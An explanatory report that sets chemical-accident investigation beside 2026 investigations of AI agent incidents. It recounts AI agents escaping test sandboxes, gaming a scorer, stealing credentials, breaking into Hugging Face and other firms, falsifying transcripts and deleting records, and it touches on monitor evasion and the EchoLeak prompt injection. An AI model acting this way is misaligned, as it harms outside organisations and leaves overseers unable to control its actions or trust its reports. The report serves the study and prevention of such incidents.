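Insurers had also directly warned the companies at two of the plants. A 2010 report for an insurer recommended that KMCO, a chemical maker in Crosby, Texas, fit remotely operated valves, particularly on its isobutylene system. KMCO did not discuss these valves in its 2014 and 2015 hazard reviews. In April 2019, a fist-sized piece of metal broke off a fitting in that system. Workers went in and closed valves by hand, but more than 10,000 pounds of isobutylene had already escaped, and the cloud exploded, killing one of the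 workers. The insurer FM Global made a similar recommendation in 2016 for TPC Group's plant in Port Neches, Texas. Explosions there in November 2019 caused $450 million of damage on site and $153 million off site.

These cases show that a voluntary standard left serious gaps at large plants long after the industry knew what to do, but they don't show how often the guidance worked. If a plant fitted the valves and an operator shut off a leak in a minute, the board probably had nothing to investigate. There could have been six accidents in 14 years whether most companies followed the advice or few did.

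The board drew the same conclusion in 2024. It asked the EPA and OSHA to make companies consider remote valves in their hazard reviews, and it asked API to change "should" to "shall" in its standards. API did this in several clauses of a revised standard in May 2026, and added requirements for tanks of flammable liquid. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026) records that the board closed its recommendation to API on 10 July. The new wording is an improvement because a company that claims to follow the standard can no longer treat those clauses as advice, but API is a trade association and can't compel anyone to adopt the standard.

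Binding rules take a long time too. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the pipeline regulator to require automatic or remote-controlled valves. The rule took effect in October 2022. In 2024 the recommendation was still open because the rule did not cover everything the board had asked for.

### The tank at Longview

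The Longview paper mill had a warning about the tank that later failed, whereas companies in the valve cases could say that the lesson came from someone else's plant.

The tank could hold 1.2 million gallons of white liquor, a caustic solution for breaking down wood chips, which the mill stored at about 200°F. In July 2025 a contractor measured the thickness of the tank's steel wall from outside. CSB's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026) reproduces part of the results, which show that the lower wall had thinned below the minimum safe thickness. The contractor judged the tank "not fit for continued service" unless the company repaired it, and recommended an internal inspection and repairs to three of the five rings of plates that formed the wall.

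The company arranged more measurements instead. The same contractor returned in October 2025 and February 2026 and both times found large areas still too thin. Meanwhile, the mill kept using the tank normally. The company did not inspect it from inside, repair the wall, take it out of service or lower its maximum fill level.

Early on 26 May 2026 a fault elsewhere in the mill stopped liquid from leaving the tank, but more kept flowing in. By 6:22 a.m. the tank was about 90% full. It burst at 7:09 and released about 900,000 gallons into a courtyard lined with workshops, where maintenance crews were waiting for their morning meetings. Of the 17 people at ground level, 11 died. A former engineer told the CSB that the mill's previous owner had put the tank in the courtyard because "that was the available area". The radio call for help did not mention white liquor, and one responder waded into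 a pool of it to rescue a colleague, thinking it was water.

The CSB hasn't yet determined why the tank failed, so it is too early to say that the recommended repairs would have prevented the failure. The board's chair, Steve Owens, said in CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Update on Investigation* (2026) that the board was "greatly concerned" that the tank had stayed in service. The company declined to comment on individual findings during the investigation, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). The workers' union asked how the company had communicated and evaluated the findings, and how they had affected its decisions about the tank.

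A better bulletin would not have helped much, because no bulletin could have been more specific than the contractor's report. Someone with the authority to restrict or empty the tank either was not clearly warned of the danger, or was warned and decided to wait.

### Do organisations forget?

Kletz, whose ICI newsletters supplied most of the first *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, argued in a book of essays that accidents recur because organisations fail to retain what they learn, according to a summary on the bookselling site AbeBooks. He said similar accidents happen in the same company every ten years or so, as the people who dealt with the last one move on to other jobs.

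After an accident, a company may add a valve, a check or a rule, and for a while everyone knows why. Years later, a new manager may see only an expensive procedure that never seems to catch anything. The more effectively the precaution prevents similar accidents, the less reason the manager may see to keep it.

The Philadelphia refinery fits this account well, since 44 years and a change of owner separated the two fires. KMCO may fit it too, if the people who read the insurer's report in 2010 had left by the time of the later hazard reviews, though the CSB's study does not report that they had. Longview doesn't fit, because ten months is too short for a company to forget, and the contractor repeated the bad measurements twice.

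Forgetting and failing to act need different remedies. Retelling old accidents is a sensible remedy for forgetting. The December 2025 Beacon revisited a leak it first covered in 2014, and the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* publishes anniversary issues on disasters such as Bhopal, which Allford thinks are especially useful to younger readers. The bulletin's editors also ask readers to predict which "repeatable accidents" the next few years will bring. Another reminder adds little when a company already knows about a danger and does nothing. Someone inside the company or at a regulator needs to be able to order the equipment out of service.

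### Counting the accidents

Judging whether accidents are becoming rarer takes overall counts, not individual failures, and the best American series of counts covers refineries. API's standard RP 754 sorts releases from process equipment by their consequences. A release counts as Tier 1, the most serious, if it kills someone, keeps an injured worker off the job, forces neighbours to evacuate, causes a costly fire, or exceeds a set quantity within an hour. Tier 2 events have smaller consequences, such as a lesser injury or a smaller release. Tiers 3 and 4 cover warning signs and the upkeep of safety systems, for example whether a site completes its emergency drills. API leaves Tiers 3 and 4 out of its annual survey, so the national figures contain few of the near misses, from which companies could learn with the least harm.

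API publishes both the number of events and a rate, which RP 754 defines as events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people.

| Year | Refineries reporting | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.0749 | 315 | 0.2226 |
| 2016 | 96 | 84 | 0.0548 | 260 | 0.1695 |
| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 234 | 0.1699 |
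| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |

Between 2012 and 2024, Tier 1 events fell by 15%, from 106 to 90, and Tier 2 events fell by 26%, from 315 to 234. Events per hour worked fell slightly less, by 13% and 24%. Tier 1 events per refinery fell more, by 30%, because 16 more refineries reported in 2024 while total hours hardly changed. Smaller refineries may have joined the survey, or companies may have cut staff. If they cut staff, a refinery with as many events as before would show a higher rate per hour.

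The starting year matters even more. API reports that its five-year average rates have fallen by about a third since 2012. But the series began in 2011, so the "five-year" average for 2012 covers only two years, including 2011, the worst on record. The latest Tier 1 average is only 13% below the rate for 2012 alone, and the Tier 1 rate in 2025 was slightly higher than in 2016. API says that the averages have levelled off, and warns that year-to-year changes are unreliable because there are so few events. The Tier 2 rate has fallen further, with the latest average 28% below the 2012 rate.

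European figures are less encouraging. Wood found an average of 33 major accidents a year from 2014 to 2018, and Bene, Daruka and Elek conclude from eMARS data that accidents with dangerous substances are not decreasing. But a count alone can't show whether each plant became safer, because it doesn't adjust for the number of plants or how much they produced.

Another approach is to look at whether the causes of accidents change. In *From Reports to Insights*, Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026) classified 81 American accidents from 2020 to early 2025, using the CSB's short summaries of cases it had not fully investigated. For each accident, they drew a chain of events and picked a primary cause from 18 categories. The accidents killed 14 people and did $3.5 billion of damage. The most common primary cause was equipment failure of the sort that inspection and maintenance should catch (22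 accidents), followed by human and organisational factors (19) and operating procedures (11).

These are familiar problems, and it is discouraging that they still rank highest. But the study doesn't measure whether plants are learning. It has no earlier period for comparison, and because it counts only accidents, its ranking would be much the same if plants had halved every kind of failure. The ranking also depends on who sorts the causes into categories. Al-Douri and colleagues cite one earlier review that ranked safety culture and emergency response first, and another that ranked design and preventive maintenance first. In their own sample, safety culture was never the primary cause, perhaps because short accident summaries rarely include enough detail to reveal it.

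Even a steep fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to shared lessons, because regulations, insurers' demands and equipment all changed over the same years. API's survey covered 81% of American refining capacity in 2012 and 95% in 2024, so the figures for the two years cover different groups of refineries. Closures can also improve the figures. The Philadelphia refinery's accidents ended when it shut, whether or not anyone elsewhere had learned from them. Better reporting makes the figures look worse, because a company that notices more small leaks will record more of them. And because the Beacon goes almost everywhere at once, it is difficult to find similar plants that never received it for comparison.

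Counting precautions would be more informative. Researchers could pick one lesson, such as fitting remote isolation valves, and check how many plants had done it before and after the guidance came out. The CSB, which has the power to send companies written questions, could ask how many of their large flammable inventories an operator can shut off from a safe distance, and ask again five years later.

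## What did the 2026 investigations of AI agent incidents find?

In 2026, AI companies investigated break-ins by their own agents, and outsiders took part on terms they had agreed with each company. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did, but much less about why people at the companies hadn't stopped them.

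### The attack on Hugging Face

Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August. One was a 37-page technical report by OpenAI, and the other was a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI traced the security failures from May to July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, focused on how the agents behaved during one week.

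The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from its target. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

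Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that, for 30–40% of its targets, no attack through the specified flaw can succeed. Many of the agents with these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score when they should have reported the problem and stopped. Some had large enough budgets to keep looking for days.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. Its technical report describes an agent in a training run on 12 May that could not reach a file it needed and left a note in a shared software library, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the library became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

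On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the library as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the library offline, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the library down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the message board was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had found it more than a week earlier, so the failure was in reporting within the company.

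By the end of 8 July, agents had a new message board and were on the internet again. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them for the others. Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems the next day. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one "worker", a process that serves datasets, to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other services, the cloud provider Modal and one that OpenAI does not name.

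Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, while investigating a separate alert raised on 19 July after agents had broken into its research systems. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The company might have taken much longer to make the connection if the agents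 had not also broken into its own systems.

The shutdown also took longer than it first seemed. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work running on that family of models, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

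Most of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up. The attack on Hugging Face came out of that effort, because the agents hoped to find records there that would show how the scoring worked.

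To study the motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Most had several reasons, but the model classified the scorer as the main one for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and the two leading motives are hard to separate because another agent's records might contain both an answer and clues about the scoring.

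Even so, the results change OpenAI's initial explanation. In July, according to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Another developer that accepted this explanation might restrict access to its answer keys and consider the problem fixed. That would have done little to prevent this incident, because the agents could already produce the flags and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

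The agents generally recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few objected. One declined to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner through a hijacked system, calling it social engineering, but the hacking continued. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

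### What OpenAI let the investigators see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood. Between 29 July and 16 August they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by delegating the reading to AI agents. They had agreed these terms with OpenAI:

- The investigation covered seven questions. They concerned which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these.
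- OpenAI excluded all other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent another.
- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.
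- The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI said that it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100.
- METR and Redwood took no payment. They did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

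The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more when they asked. The investigators picked messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. For most of the messages about Hugging Face, they couldn't find that agent in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

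OpenAI at first preferred not to collect a fuller set of transcripts because it expected this to take too long. It changed its mind in mid-August and supplied about 1,200, some of which the investigators already had. The final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the transcripts, but it was free to refuse. If it had, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity, with a warning about the missing activity.

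Some readers objected to the word "independent" in the title of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that the paper "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", pointing out that OpenAI could cut passages it disliked and refuse future access if it disliked the conclusions.

The investigators considered the exercise an excellent precedent. They had kept the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge, and they stated that OpenAI had not. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

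The commenter goes too far. A company with full control of the text would probably not have published an account of 700 of its agents attacking another firm to fool a check that the company had never installed. One of the investigators also felt free to write a personal essay the same week, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the incident "a major warning shot". The objection is much stronger when applied to the investigation's scope, because OpenAI let the investigators reach their own conclusions about the agents but not about the company.

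### Anthropic finds its own incidents

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the review. Staff began it on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. They reviewed 141,006 test runs in total and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

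The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest incident dated from April, so attacker and victim could both have missed an intrusion for three months, until a competitor's disclosure prompted someone to look. The disclosure served the purpose of a safety bulletin within three days.

All three incidents happened in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a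 company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and that the newest one had stopped when it learned otherwise. Anthropic withdrew much of this in a longer assessment on 9 September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

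Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because when staff reran the model from points in its transcript, it usually carried on attacking. It may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

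Anthropic tested whether newer models would do the same in a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. This is a modest improvement for behaviour of this kind. Anthropic is cautious about the figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

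The September assessment also added a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its task. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, before the outside review began. Anthropic then extended the search far beyond its cyber tests, to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

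The agents in OpenAI's incidents often had impossible tasks, and in at least two of Anthropic's incidents the model could not reach the target it was supposed to attack. This shared problem is easy to fix, at least in principle. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before giving it to a model. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

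Neither change would be enough alone. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection or a false statement that the model was offline can't explain the actions. The case supports Anthropic's later view that part of the problem lay in the model. In September, Anthropic still planned to assess the transcripts from that test.

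METR is also investigating the four Anthropic incidents, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. Under the agreement Anthropic announced on 9 September, METR can see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and the two sides can extend it. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. By late November, METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its publications, so the only detailed findings about them still came from Anthropic.

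### What the outsiders added

The outside investigators' most worrying discovery at OpenAI was that agents had falsified the record in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's researchers had told the investigators that the company's own scans for severe deception, which were still under way, had found nothing notable. That may well have been accurate, since small tests are not severe deception. But the investigators did not learn that the falsification had succeeded until their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied the fuller set of transcripts.

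Outsiders have since examined one of the subjects that OpenAI excluded in August. In a three-week exercise, one employee from METR and one from Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the original attack and similar risks across the industry.

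The decisions that people at OpenAI made before the attack are harder to examine from outside. OpenAI has said publicly that on-call staff let the test run continue on 27 June, and that leaders were unaware of the message board when the company restarted testing. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Wijk and colleagues could study a period that included 27 June, but OpenAI's terms excluded its handling of the incident. Those terms ruled out the kind of questions that the Flixborough inquiry was able to answer, such as who attended the meeting that chose the bypass and what they were worried about.

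## How can an investigator establish why an AI agent misbehaved?

A chemical investigator works backwards from the damage, asking at each stage what had to be true for the next event to happen. The answers form a causal tree, which branches wherever an event needed more than one condition. For the furnace explosion at Monaca, a short version has four levels:

1. The furnace exploded because gas from the working furnaces met lit pilot flames.
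2. The gas got in because both valves on the line were open.
3. The valves were open because an engineer new to the task chose them by mistake on a screen of near-identical tags, and because no interlock kept the second one shut.
4. There was no interlock because Shell relied on 11 written procedures to prevent backflow.

Each level needs different evidence. Wreckage can establish the first, and control system records can establish the second. The third requires an interview and a look at the screen, and the fourth requires the company's own hazard studies. The investigator also asks, for each condition, whether the accident would have happened without it. At a chemical plant, the answer usually comes from calculation or a small-scale test, because repeating the accident would be too dangerous. Someone investigating an AI incident can sometimes get a better answer by running the same agent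 from the same point hundreds of times, if the company has kept the model and the test environment.

### What to ask for

Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where a standard scheme sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organisation. For AI agents they propose three kinds of cause:

- **Cognitive errors** are closest to the incident. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a bad decision or carries out a decision badly. These are labels for behaviour, and don't imply that agents think like people.
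- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, such as vague instructions, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden commands.
- **System factors** stay the same from task to task. They include the training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system, and details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the attack, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two failures would probably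 need different fixes.

METR published a framework, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, defines a propensity as what a model will try to do. According to The Decoder, METR's questions fall into two groups. The first group covers the incident, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers the behaviour's origins, including whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search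 the training data.

Neither framework covers management in much detail. Ezell and colleagues have no separate category for supervision or the organisation, which are the top two levels of the aviation scheme. METR's questions about origins, as The Decoder reports them, concern training and not the people who decided to keep a test running. An investigator who used only these lists at Monaca could explain why the engineer chose the wrong valves without asking why Shell had nothing but written procedures to prevent an explosion.

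### Preserving records and rebuilding the sequence

The first job is to preserve the evidence. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with timestamps and version numbers. Developers should also record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

Developers may not ordinarily keep logs long enough for an investigation. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic took about three months to find the break-in from April 2026, and longer to find the one from January. Those break-ins happened in tests, but if a customer's agent did the same thing, the logs could be deleted before anyone looked at them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier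 work, such as agents that make purchases or give financial advice.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. On 6 July OpenAI replaced its compromised software library with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it and could have edited the messages. The investigators found that agents had tried to delete messages, but found no attempt that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents changed the record much.

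Next the investigator has to put events in order, because a cause must come before its effect. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes of the known time. Where known times were sparse, an estimate could be off by hours.

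When they repeated their check for missing records on the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action that produced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and a likely author for six more.

### Rerunning the agents

A record shows what an agent did once. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent might act differently the next time. Anthropic found from reruns that the research model that stopped its attack would usually have continued. Without the reruns, other developers might have concluded that newer models can be relied on to stop.

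Investigators could not do this for most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model.

When an investigator can rerun the task, the most informative reruns change one condition and keep the others fixed. Wijk and colleagues found a few agents that considered alerting a human. One noted that it had no user to notify, and another decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. An investigator could, for example, give agents a tool for reporting problems in half the reruns and count how many use it. If many did, the lack of a reporting channel was part of the cause, and the developer could fix it easily. If hardly any did, the misbehavior must have another explanation.

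The number of reruns an investigator needs depends on the size of the effect. If a model attacks 80% of the time under one condition and 30% under another, 20 reruns of each will usually reveal the difference. The investigator would need nearly 300 of each to distinguish 80% from 70% reliably. That many is practical for a short task but not for one in which each agent works for days.

Reruns have other limits. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, and a single agent in a copy of the test might never get that far. An investigator could give it a saved copy of the message board, but no other agents would be there to answer its questions. A model that recognises it is in a simulation may also take more risks than it would on the real internet.

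### Interviewing staff and searching the training data

Staff know things that aren't in the logs. One of the OpenAI researchers interviewed by Wijk and colleagues pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. More than one researcher said that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. These remarks suggest what to look for in the training data, but they don't establish a cause.

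The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to search training episodes with classifiers, which are AI models that read each episode and answer a fixed question, such as whether the agent used notes left by another agent. Besides counting these episodes, investigators need to check whether agents earned higher rewards when they used such notes. If agents that used a message board in May scored no better than the rest, reward for using it is a poor explanation of what happened in July.

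A stronger test, called an ablation, is to retrain the model without the suspect episodes and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR suggests ablations for especially thorough investigations, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Even an ablation can give a misleading result when several causes act together. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. If any two of three changes were enough to cause the flattery, removing one at a time would make each look harmless. An investigator would have to remove them in combinations, and each combination would require another training run.

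### Why did the agents fear a check that did not exist?

The agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would fail them for cheating, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. This belief is a good test case for these methods. The table traces it back to its causes, as a chemical investigator would trace an open valve.

| Question | Likely answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why attack Hugging Face? | To learn how the scorer worked | Supported by the agents' reasoning and messages |
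| Why fear the scorer? | The instructions threatened failure for using any flaw but the specified one, and agents inferred from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would check | Supported by the instructions and the agents' reasoning |
| Why cheat at all? | Many agents had impossible tasks | Supported, but only part of the explanation |
| Why not report that the task was impossible? | Training may have rewarded passing scores, however agents got them | Conjecture |
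| Why did nobody stop them sooner? | Staff let an earlier run continue, and leaders didn't know about the message board | OpenAI's own account, which the outside investigators did not examine |
| Why did staff let the earlier run continue? | Time pressure or unclear responsibility, perhaps | Conjecture |

The lower links in the causal chain are fairly well supported. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. In its first message, it asked other agents for ideas. It also expected a check, which was a reasonable but incorrect inference from what it had read.

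Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents that week. If 30% of the tasks were impossible (the low end of the estimate) and OpenAI spread them evenly, even 20,000 agents would have included about 6,000 with impossible tasks. Only about 1,200 agents used the board. So at least four in five agents with impossible tasks did not use it, perhaps because they had smaller budgets, ran on a different model or never found it. Comparing them with the agents that used the board would be one of the most useful steps in an investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI selected their transcripts for signs of the attack or of contact with the board.

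The false belief is an error of understanding, in Ezell and colleagues' terms, but correcting it would not have solved much. If OpenAI had told the agents that nobody would check, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, but they would probably still have submitted answers obtained by cheating. If OpenAI had actually installed the check, the agents would have had the same reason to attack. The belief therefore fails the OECD's test for a root cause. The agents' willingness to cheat is a better candidate, and to explain it, investigators would have to look at training.

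There is little evidence about the role of training, because OpenAI kept it out of the investigation's scope and redacted some context about how it had trained the main model. The transcripts offer one hint: agents went to great lengths to disguise their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. They say the agents may instead have got the idea from the benchmark's paper or from general knowledge of how scorers work. The training data might show which explanation is right.

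### Falsified records and AI analysts

All of this analysis depends on the transcripts, and agents had falsified tool outputs in some of them. The 96 known cases are just over 7% of the total, but the true figure is probably higher because the search that found them missed several others, including one by the agent that started the message board. The investigators' first search for deception found none of the falsification. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and around half did under looser definitions.

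In one of the small tests that Wijk and colleagues found, a command should have printed a particular word and then paused, but the transcript shows a different word and no pause. The agents' reasoning also often described what they were doing. The investigators couldn't rule out tampering that left no trace, but they argued that if there had been any, they would expect to see some cases between these crude tests and perfect concealment. That argument is good for this set of transcripts but will be weaker for later models, because these agents improved their methods considerably in about two days.

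The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Reading 1,300 transcripts of even one million tokens each would take one person more than 30 years full-time, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had also taken part in the attack.

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and tended to bury the most important findings. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

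More worryingly, the analysts tended to accept the reasoning of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analyst did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change, even though those agents were complicit.

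This bias matters for the causal tree because AI analysts also classified the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues read many messages and selected passages themselves, so the broad finding about the scorer doesn't depend on the analysts alone. But they warn that the analysts' summaries may make the agents seem more honest or better organised than they were. They did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

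Analysis on this scale is expensive. This investigation used about $400,000 of model usage, and the model usage alone for 35 like it would use up the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' usage limit tenfold, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The usage was mainly for reading and classification, so large numbers of reruns, or a new training run, would cost extra.

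### Better evidence

Developers can make records of an agent's actions harder to falsify. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as critical to security. At least one copy of the records needs to be somewhere the agent can't reach, so that it can't alter every copy.

Records kept by the victim can also help. Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. An investigator could check whether the agents' transcripts account for them. The agents also had extensive access to Hugging Face's systems, so the two records are not fully independent, but falsifying both consistently would be much harder than falsifying one.

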